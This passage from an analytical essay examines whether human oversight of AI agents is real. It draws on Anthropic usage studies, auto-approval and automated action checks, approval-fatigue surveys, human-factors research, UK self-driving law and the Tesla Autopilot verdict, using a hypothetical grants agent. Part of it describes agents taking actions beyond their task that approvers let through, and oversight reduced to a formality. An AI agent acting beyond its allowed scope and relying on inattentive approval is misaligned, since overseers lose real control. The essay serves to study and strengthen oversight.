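None of these methods shows how people use an agent once they have it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported on millions of interactions from two sources. The company could study whole working sessions in Claude Code, but nearly all of them were about software. Anthropic's public API, through which customers connect their own programs to Claude, covered many more uses, but there the company could analyse only individual tool calls, the actions an agent takes through a tool, without linking them into sessions.

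Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

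Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may just have been changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also have given it harder tasks. And the data on experience cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start.

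Interruptions are also weak evidence that someone is watching. A user who interrupts 9 percent of turns may have followed the other 91 percent closely or not watched them at all. Software is also unusually easy to check, because one can run it and see whether it works. The caseworker can't test a landlord's letter that way, so she might not learn to supervise in the same way.

The study's most quoted figure is the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. Growth was steady across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that capability wasn't the only cause. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because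 a faster model finishes sooner without being any less independent.

Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is how long a person would need, not how long the model works, and Anthropic accepts that the two aren't directly comparable. Better support comes from the company's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

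On the API, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop. The share with some human involvement was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and checks showed that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds. But Anthropic can't see later reviews inside a customer's own system, which would make the true figures higher. A study of this kind could easily miss the caseworker, because her button is in the city's software.

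### Who produces the level in use

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy seen in practice. The model affects it by stopping to ask questions, which Claude Code did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The user affects it by turning on automatic approval or interrupting, and the product affects it through its default settings and controls. Testing a model before release therefore cannot determine its level of autonomy in use.

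This is a good account of how the level comes about, but one company can be responsible for more than one of the three contributions. Anthropic is responsible for two in Claude Code, since it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous and also builds the product and chooses its defaults. The contributions are more spread out with the grants agent, where one firm trained the model, the vendor built the product, and the city decides how many caseworkers there are.

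A later change to Claude Code showed how much an agent's level depends on the product it runs in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on most individual and team plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, an automated check reviews actions and blocks those it judges risky. Claude then looks for another way or asks the user, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People who had set their own default kept it, but for everyone else on those plans the nominal level rose without their choosing it.

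Many users had already chosen to see fewer permission prompts. In June 2026, 25 percent of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about system commands. A rater who relied on the manual that month would have said that the product asks before it acts, which was wrong for at least a quarter of interactive sessions.

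A second set of usage data comes closer to the record of decisions that a rater needs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change and what code to write). Claude took about ten actions per user prompt overall, about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions.

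Planning and execution decisions should be counted separately, because a combined figure depends on how finely the rater divides the work. Suppose a session has 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions. At the average rates, the user makes 7 + 8 = 15 of the 50, or 30 percent. If another rater groups the same execution work into 10 larger decisions, the user makes 7 + 2 = 9 of 20, or 45 percent. Counting also gives a decision about a file name the same weight as one about what to build. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and are presumably more autonomous.

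### What a rating establishes and how long it lasts

Applied to the grants agent, the four kinds of evidence would give findings that are all true and that answer different questions:

| Evidence | Finding | What it helps to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The caseworker can reverse any decision before it goes out | Nominal level |
| Code | A decision goes out unless someone reverses it in time | Nominal level |
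| Assisted evaluation | The agent needs a user's feedback to get 95 percent of cases right | Capability |
| Usage records | The caseworker opens 100 files out of 1,000 | Level in use |

If the documents and the code conflict, the rater should rely on the code, since the agent runs on it. If the nominal level and the level in use differ, the report should include both. The difference shows that the caseworker has a right she mostly doesn't use, and someone then has to find out why. A careful rating can establish which controls a particular user had over a particular task on a given date, and how often she used them.

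Ratings go out of date quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which describes products as they were on 31 December 2025, says that Claude Code needs the user's explicit approval to edit files. Seven and a half months later, that was no longer the default. The range of L1 to L4 may still be correct, but the typical user has moved towards L4.

Like an autonomy certificate, a nominal rating lapses when someone changes the agent, including its permissions or default settings. The level in use can change even when the agent doesn't, so it needs regular measurement. For an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a week, a weekly count of the files the caseworker opens is reasonable and takes little effort, because the city's software can log them. If she is ill for a week and nobody replaces her, the count is zero, and all 1,000 decisions go out as they would at level 7, although the agent's nominal level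 is still 6.

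## Checking that human control is real

The caseworker has the right to reverse any decision the grants agent makes, but she has no effect on the outcome of 900 of the week's 1,000 files because she can't find out in time which decisions she would want to reverse. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes the same situation among bosses and their subordinates. It calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A boss who knows too little can lose much of the real authority while keeping all of the formal authority.

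### The boss who knows too little

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choose between several projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one is so bad that doing nothing is better than picking at random. If the principal investigates, she learns everything with probability $E$ and nothing otherwise. The agent learns everything with probability $e$ and nothing otherwise. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent wants. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

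The agent therefore has real authority when the agent is informed and the principal isn't:

$$P(\text{agent has real authority}) = (1-E)\,e$$

The caseworker is the principal, and she reads one file in ten, so $E$ is 0.1. Suppose the AI agent has the facts it needs for nine files in ten, so $e$ is 0.9. The agent then has real authority with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or in 810 files a week, even though she can veto any of its decisions. If the city hired four more caseworkers, the five of them could read half the files, and the probability would fall to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

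The model rests on several assumptions, some of which fit the grant case badly:

- Nobody acts without information. The caseworker and the AI agent both lack it with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and in the model nothing would then happen. The grants agent sends a letter anyway. Its decisions therefore stand in 900 files, including 90 where it didn't have the facts.
- Whether the principal is informed has nothing to do with whether the agent is. But the caseworker might be able to pick out the 100 files that the agent knows least about. The agent would then have real authority over the other 900, which is more than before, yet nobody would get a decision made without the facts.
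- The two parties want similar enough things for approval to make sense. If the caseworker would have agreed with 90 percent of the agent's 810 decisions, she has lost 81 that she would have made differently. If she would have agreed with all of them, losing real authority costs her nothing.
- Information is all or nothing. A caseworker who spent 2.4 minutes on each of the 1,000 files would know a little about all of them, which the model leaves out.
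- Both parties choose how hard to investigate, and the principal can't use pay to make the agent want what she wants. The harder she investigates, the less the agent bothers to, because she is more likely to overrule him. Software doesn't lose heart like this. And it is the city, through its staffing, that decides how much the caseworker can investigate.

In this model, an approver who lacks information does best by approving proposals unread, so telling the caseworker to be more careful won't give her back real authority. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and the city has created both.

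### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation can also make the approver less informed than before. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate what they can and leave him the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

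Taking over requires skills that monitoring doesn't maintain. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. An expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a beginner, and he will have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. He also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of monitors was relying on skills learned through manual work, and that later generations would never have those skills.

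People also struggle to keep watching a display on which very little happens. Experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person can't do it for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

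A more serious problem would remain even if the operator never lost concentration. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is making them well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If someone can write down the rules completely, the computer will apply them faster and to more data than he can follow. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, his judgement is a poor standard for checking it, and he can only decide whether its decisions seem acceptable.

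The argument about taking over is weaker for grants than for power stations. An application doesn't change while the caseworker reads it, and she can decide it from scratch in 24 minutes. But the argument about watching applies fully. If the agent gets 2 percent of cases wrong, she will find one mistake in every 50 files, or every 20 hours of careful reading. A caseworker who joined after the city bought the agent may never have decided an application herself.

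Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She also thought if people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed people could follow, even if this was less efficient. The city could have the caseworker decide some files each week before she sees the agent's answer. That would take time she doesn't have. This fits Bainbridge's point that the automated systems that least often need human help may need the greatest investment in training, which she called perhaps the final irony.

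### Experiments on taking over

Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested how well people take over from a machine at different levels of automation. They used their own ten-level scale, which divides four jobs between person and computer: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* reports the results for 30 university students playing a computer game, in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of the screen before they got there. The students did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, and each time the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the game froze three times while the student answered questions about what was going on.

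The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. But they recovered worse from a failure if they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Endsley and Kaber attributed this to the students thinking about what came next instead of the current state of the game. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to be a fuller account of the same experiment, concludes that automation helps people most when it carries out a task, but only while it works. When it fails, people who have not been carrying out the task themselves recover less well.

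At level 8 on this scale, the computer chose an option and carried it out. Students understood the state of the game better at this level than when they did everything by hand, but it was one of the two levels with poor recovery. An approver who can explain what a machine is doing may therefore still be unable to take over from it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment measured understanding and recovery in separate trials, and 30 students is a small sample for comparing ten levels.

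In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a larger body of evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped to write. It pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people did. They then measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

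| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| How heavy the workload felt | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus went with better results while the automation worked and worse results after it broke down. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect was strongest in the six experiments that compared a machine that only analyses information with one that also chooses or carries out an action. In these experiments, tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown, although only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The city moved from the first kind of machine to the second when it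 let its agent grant and refuse applications instead of only summarising them.

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who had already criticised levels as a basis for design, looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear control-room simulator, either manually or guided by a computer system at one of three degrees of automation, with eight crews in each condition. Awareness of the situation rose with automation, contrary to the effect, and more automation did not make the crews perform worse after a failure.

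Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer system helping the crews kept working. In the awareness test, crews had to say which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were. With eight crews per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and it didn't measure how well the crews did when nothing failed. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of touch.

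The point about the valve is the strongest of these, and it matters for the grant case because the automation itself makes the mistakes there. But the reply doesn't show that the effect exists among professionals, and Wickens and colleagues say this is still an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning have argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one are a poor basis for predicting the other. A rater therefore has to test the caseworker on real files rather than assume she has lost control just because the agent has a high level.

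### People who approve what AI agents do

Evidence about people supervising AI agents comes mostly from programmers, whose agents often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because a careful user would also accept 93 percent of requests if that many were reasonable.

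Surveys better show how carefully people read. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves. One interviewee said that stopping to read defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77 percent said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

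In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. Of these, 64 percent often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent did. A manager who saw such a developer checking code line by line might conclude that the agent was under close control, but the developer could be approving its other actions without reading them.

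Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. If that is true elsewhere, human approval is the least reliable check on the agents with the most autonomy. The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample.

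In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used seven months of records to follow 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 percent, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code by human authors in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues.

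They interpret this as habituation, but the agents may also have got better at writing code, and the study didn't measure code quality directly. Their main reply is that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but this isn't decisive because good code needs fewer comments. We can't tell from the records whether scrutiny fell too far, only that it fell.

Sometimes a request for approval leaves out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request showed the user a command but not its effect on the files, so reading the request carefully wouldn't help much. The caseworker has the same problem with the 50 applicants whose letters the agent never opened.

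*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people who don't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action, and approved 96 of the 238 excessive ones (40 percent). Another group of 35 set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether to allow them, forbid them or be asked each time. They mostly chose to be asked. They got about 11 requests each instead of 18, but approved 133 of the 199 excessive ones they saw (67 percent).

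Fatigue can't easily explain this, because the group with fewer requests approved a larger share of the excessive ones, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. But the groups also differed in other ways. The rule-setters saw only the requests that their rules hadn't settled, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later. People may also want some of the excessive actions. Of the 34 people in the first group, 30 let the assistant make a fairly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Participants reported high control under every design, including the one where they let the most excessive actions through, so the caseworker's feeling that she is in charge would be poor evidence that she is.

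### The human share of the outcome

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, proposed a way to put a number on what the person contributes. They call it responsibility, but they mean a causal contribution, which is separate from blame. The measure uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. For a yes-or-no decision with probability $p$, it is

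$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Let $Y$ be the machine's output and $Z$ the final decision. The human share is the uncertainty about the decision that is left once one knows the output, divided by the uncertainty there was at the start:

$$R = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Suppose the agent recommends refusal in 30 percent of cases, and the caseworker reverses 2 percent of its recommended refusals and 2 percent of its recommended approvals. The final refusal rate is 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.308, so the decision has an entropy of 0.891 bits. Once the recommendation is known, the only remaining uncertainty is whether she reversed it, which has an entropy of 0.141 bits. Her share of the decision's entropy is 0.141 / 0.891, or about 16 percent.

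| She reverses | Final refusals | Uncertainty at the start | Uncertainty left | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of each kind | 30.8% | 0.891 bits | 0.141 bits | 16% |
| 20% of each kind | 38.0% | 0.958 bits | 0.722 bits | 75% |

Both rows could describe the same week. If the caseworker reads 100 of the 1,000 files at random and reverses 20 percent of those decisions, she reverses 2 percent of all decisions. Her share is 75 percent for the files she reads, zero for the others and 16 percent for the whole week. Like an average autonomy level, the 16 percent figure describes neither group of files. Douer and Meyer applied their model to autonomous weapons and found that the human share was often low even when people had major functions.

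A serious flaw in the measure is that it counts random reversals as much as considered ones. A caseworker who rolled a die and reversed one recommendation in five without opening a file would also get 75 percent. If she tossed a coin to decide each application, she would get 100 percent. But if she read every file thoroughly and agreed with the agent each time, she would get zero. She would also get zero if she reversed every recommendation, because the agent's recommendation would then perfectly predict the outcome.

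The share alone therefore doesn't prove whether the caseworker has control. Someone has to check whether she reverses the right decisions, for example by having a colleague independently decide a sample of the same files. Douer and Meyer also assume that the person's and the machine's behaviour doesn't change and that the analyst knows it fully, but the studies of programmers suggest that people's behaviour changes within months.

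### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer an alternative to levels in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted more than a soldier pressing a button whenever a light came on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two conditions for it:

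- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual decisions. If the agent reliably did what the city intends, paying people in hardship and refusing everyone else, and an official understood how it worked and was accountable for it, the agent would be under meaningful human control even at the top of every autonomy scale. An agent at a lower level could fail both conditions. The grants agent fails tracking for the 50 applicants whose letters it didn't open, because it isn't responding to the facts that matter.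 The caseworker probably doesn't satisfy tracing, since she has had no chance to learn what mistakes the agent makes, though an engineer at the vendor might.

This is better than an autonomy level at exposing approval that is only a formality. It also covers the designers, whom most levels leave out. But using it as a test of power raises several objections.

One difficulty is that the people involved may have different reasons. The city may want fewer wrongful refusals, while the vendor wants fewer complaints about fraud. An agent that follows the vendor's reasons is tracking human reasons, but the city would hardly call that control. A rater has to decide whose reasons count as relevant, which is often what the parties are arguing about.

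Responding to reasons is also different from obeying a person. Suppose the caseworker reverses a grant by mistake and the agent pays it anyway, because the applicant clearly qualifies. The agent has arguably responded to the city's reasons better than she did, but it has also taken away her veto. Pettit bases his account of domination on the capacity to interfere, so on his view an agent that can override people at will has power over them even if it only does so for good reasons.

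Douer and Meyer object that broad policies of meaningful human control are misleading, because a designer can't learn from them how much the person contributes. This is a fair criticism of the slogan but less so of the two conditions, tracking and tracing, which give a designer things to examine, such as whether the agent's decision changes when a relevant fact does. Still, there is no agreed scale for how much tracking is enough. Tracing is also limited because it is about responsibility, and an official may understand the agent perfectly and accept blame for what it does without having permission to change its instructions.

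### Signs that an approver has lost real authority

The city could look for several signs that the caseworker's control is not real, but no single measurement is conclusive. The city would have to rule out an innocent explanation for each sign.

| Sign | How to check | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| She has less time than a decision takes | Time some careful readings and compare them with her hours | Most files are simple |
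| She sees only what the agent selected | Give a colleague the full records for a sample of files | The agent selected everything relevant |
| She spends as long on easy files as on hard ones | Look at the times in the software's log | She reads the hard ones somewhere else |
| She misses mistakes that the city has planted | Add invented applications with known errors | The planted errors are harder to see than real ones |
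| Outcomes stay the same when she is away | Compare refusals in weeks with and without her | The agent made few mistakes in those weeks |
| She can't decide a file without the agent | Have her decide some before she sees its answer | She is new to the job |

Planted mistakes are the most informative of these, because they distinguish an approver who agrees with a good agent from one who isn't checking its decisions. Suppose the city adds 20 invented applications that the agent has wrongly refused. If the caseworker catches two, she may be reading only a tenth of the files and approving the rest unread. If she catches 18, her low rate of reversals probably means that the agent is good. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine if someone artificially raises its failure rate, so the city should use few such files and tell her afterwards which they were.

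Comparing the weeks when she is away with the weeks when she is at work applies Dahl's measure directly. If her absence changes no applicant's chance of a grant, she has no power over the decisions, regardless of her job description. But these signs don't show whether that power has gone to the city, the agent builder or the agent.

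## Who gains control when the user loses it

If outcomes stay the same when the caseworker is away, we can conclude that the agent now decides only if nobody else has gained the control she lost. The city, the agent builder or the model developer could have gained it. Lawmakers have faced this problem with cars, because a statute on automated driving has to name someone who is responsible for a journey when the person in the driver's seat isn't driving.

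### The driver's responsibilities in British law

Britain has one statute for compensation and another mainly for safety and criminal offences. The first part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, *Automated vehicles* (in its 2022 text), contains the compensation rules. They apply when a car on a government list is driving itself, meaning that no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. If the car causes an accident, its insurer must pay for injuries and most damage to other property, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone drove badly. The person in charge of the car can usually claim too, unless she wholly caused the accident by negligently letting the car drive itself at the wrong time. After settling a claim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who is liable for the accident, which might be the company that wrote the software.

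The second statute, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), introduces the "user-in-charge", a person who is in the car and could take control while an authorised feature drives. She is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, so she commits no offence if it runs a red light. She still has to be fit and qualified to drive, pay any tolls and answer for where she leaves the car parked. The Act also makes it an offence for her to use a car that any careful user would have seen was in a dangerous state.

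The user's immunity can end during a journey. If the car asks her to take over and she hasn't done so when the time runs out, she becomes responsible for how it drives. But the government's rules must aim to ensure that she has enough time and that the car copes safely if she doesn't respond. If an offence happens because the car fails to cope, she keeps her immunity. The SAE scale doesn't require a level 3 car to cope safely when the user doesn't respond.

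Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car able to drive itself safely and legally. If the car does something that would be an offence with a person in control, the company isn't guilty of that offence, but the government can order it to prevent similar incidents, compensate people or pay a penalty. The company commits a crime only through separate wrongdoing, such as giving the government false information about safety. The maximum sentence for that is 14 years in prison if accurate information would have revealed an increased risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

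| Job or duty | When a person is driving | When an authorised feature is driving |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and braking | Driver | The car's equipment |
| Facing prosecution for careless driving | Driver | Usually nobody |
| Keeping the car's driving safe and legal | Driver | The authorised company |
| Handling problems when nobody in the car is in charge | Does not arise | A licensed operator |
| Compensating an injured pedestrian | Driver's insurer, if the driver was at fault | The car's insurer, if the car caused the accident |
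| Deciding where the feature may drive itself | Does not arise | The government, in the authorisation |

The UK Parliament defines a car as travelling autonomously when its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. "Control" here means only control of the vehicle's movement, so that is all the equipment gains. The driver's other responsibilities go to several parties, except for one responsibility that lapses. The government also gains the power to suspend an authorisation after a traffic infraction. A single authorisation can cover every car of a type, so a minister can stop thousands of cars more easily than thousands of separate drivers.

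These rules are still largely untested. The government can't authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. It opened a consultation on a draft in June 2026 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

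The rules for taxi and bus services came first, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. But *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that London's first robotaxi service did not use the new driverless permits. Its cars, which Wayve operates with Uber, have ordinary private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver. A passenger who saw the steering wheel turn by itself could easily be wrong about who was legally the driver.

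### The verdict against Tesla

A person can also remain the driver while a company's choices affect what happens. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature at SAE level 2, which left him responsible for watching the road. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, drove past a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

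In August 2025, a jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled and wasn't a defendant. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive, and that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. According to Marquette Law School, the judge had earlier ruled that a reasonable jury could find the feature defective because drivers could turn it on where it wasn't designed to work, such as the two-lane street where McGee crashed.

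A jury has to divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100 percent, so its percentages don't measure how much power each party had over the outcome. Suppose 1,000 drivers drop their phones while driving on such a street. With Autopilot available, ten look down long enough to hit a parked car. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot there, more drivers would have kept their eyes on the road, and only four would have crashed. So Tesla could have prevented 60 percent of the crashes by changing the software, and the drivers could have prevented 100 percent by leaving their phones on the floor. These figures add up to 160 percent because either party could have prevented the same six crashes. One party can therefore have more power over an outcome without the other having less.

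Tesla's supporters reject the jury's view of the company's part in the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features. It adds that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the extra features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard in the industry. Some of those features also carried risks, since a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for hazards that aren't there and be hit from behind.

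The argument about other cars may matter in Florida law, which judges a design by the technical knowledge of its time, but it is weak evidence about power. Even if every maker had left out the same safeguard, each could still have included it. The argument about the accelerator is stronger. If McGee would have looked for his phone even with Autopilot off, blocking Autopilot on that street would have changed nothing, and the choice of whether to block it would have given Tesla no power over this crash.

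The verdict still stands, but an appeals court may overturn it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in February 2026 to set it aside. Tesla appealed, and Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the states want the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the $200 million in punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

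Whatever the appeal court decides, the case is a reason not to treat an autonomy level as a division of responsibility. At level 2, the driver has to watch the road all the time, but the jury still assigned some responsibility to the maker for contributing to his failure to do so, and none to Autopilot itself.

### A liability scale for AI agents

Some researchers want to apply the same approach to AI agents. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder, Smakman, Dunlop and Sussman for the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy as a guide to who should be liable for harm. A rater considers how general the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how the agent acts, and what outside tools it can use.

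| Level | The agent | Who should bear liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Does narrow tasks under substantial oversight | Mostly the user |
| 3–4 | Makes more of the decisions itself | Responsibility starts to move to developers |
| 5 | Decides and acts with minimal human involvement | Developers bear more of it |

The brief is inconsistent about level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to move at that level, but the main text treats users as "in charge" up to level 3 and moves liability away from them at levels 4 and 5. The brief also suggests that strict liability, under which a party pays even if it took reasonable care, might suit level 5. All of this concerns tort law, which lets people claim compensation from whoever harmed them, even without a contract.

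Interface bases the scale on the principle that liability should follow control. It presents the British statutes as a precedent but overstates them by describing makers as directly liable for driving offences. The principle is reasonable, because making a user pay for a harm she couldn't prevent won't prevent similar harms.

The scale is harder to apply to the grants agent because the scale has only two parties, developers and users. "Developers" covers everyone who builds the model, supplies the software around it or otherwise shapes what the agent does. Under the brief, they would often be jointly responsible, since a victim can't be expected to work out which of them made the crucial choice. That would help a family that wrongly lost a grant to get compensation. But it would treat the model developer and the agent builder as one party, and a judgement about power has to distinguish them.

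The city is hard to classify because it sets the eligibility rules, as a developer might, but also uses the agent. If we count the city and the caseworker together as the user, the city's liability falls when the caseworker loses control, even though the city caused much of that loss by employing only one caseworker for 1,000 files. A scale that measures how little control the user has can therefore reduce the liability of the party that took control away.

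Interface recognises that if less control always meant less liability, users might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly because they expected someone else to pay. The worry is greater for agents than for cars because no authority approves agents before people use them, so users are responsible for choosing a suitable one. The brief therefore argues that neither side should escape liability completely.

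A calculation for the grant case shows how large the city's share would need to be. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 20 applicants a week and each wrongful refusal does $3,000 of harm. The caseworker reads a tenth of the files and catches two of the mistakes. Nine more caseworkers could read the rest and catch the other 18, preventing $54,000 of harm a week. If each costs the city $1,500 a week, all nine cost $13,500, so hiring them would clearly be worthwhile overall. But if the city has to pay only a share $s$ of the harm, hiring them saves it money only when

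$$54{,}000\,s > 13{,}500, \quad \text{or} \quad s > 0.25$$

If the city bore less than a quarter of the liability, it would save money by leaving the files unread. The vendor would then pay for most of the harm, but it doesn't employ the caseworkers. It could improve the agent. It could also demand more caseworkers as a condition of the contract, if the city needed the vendor enough to agree.

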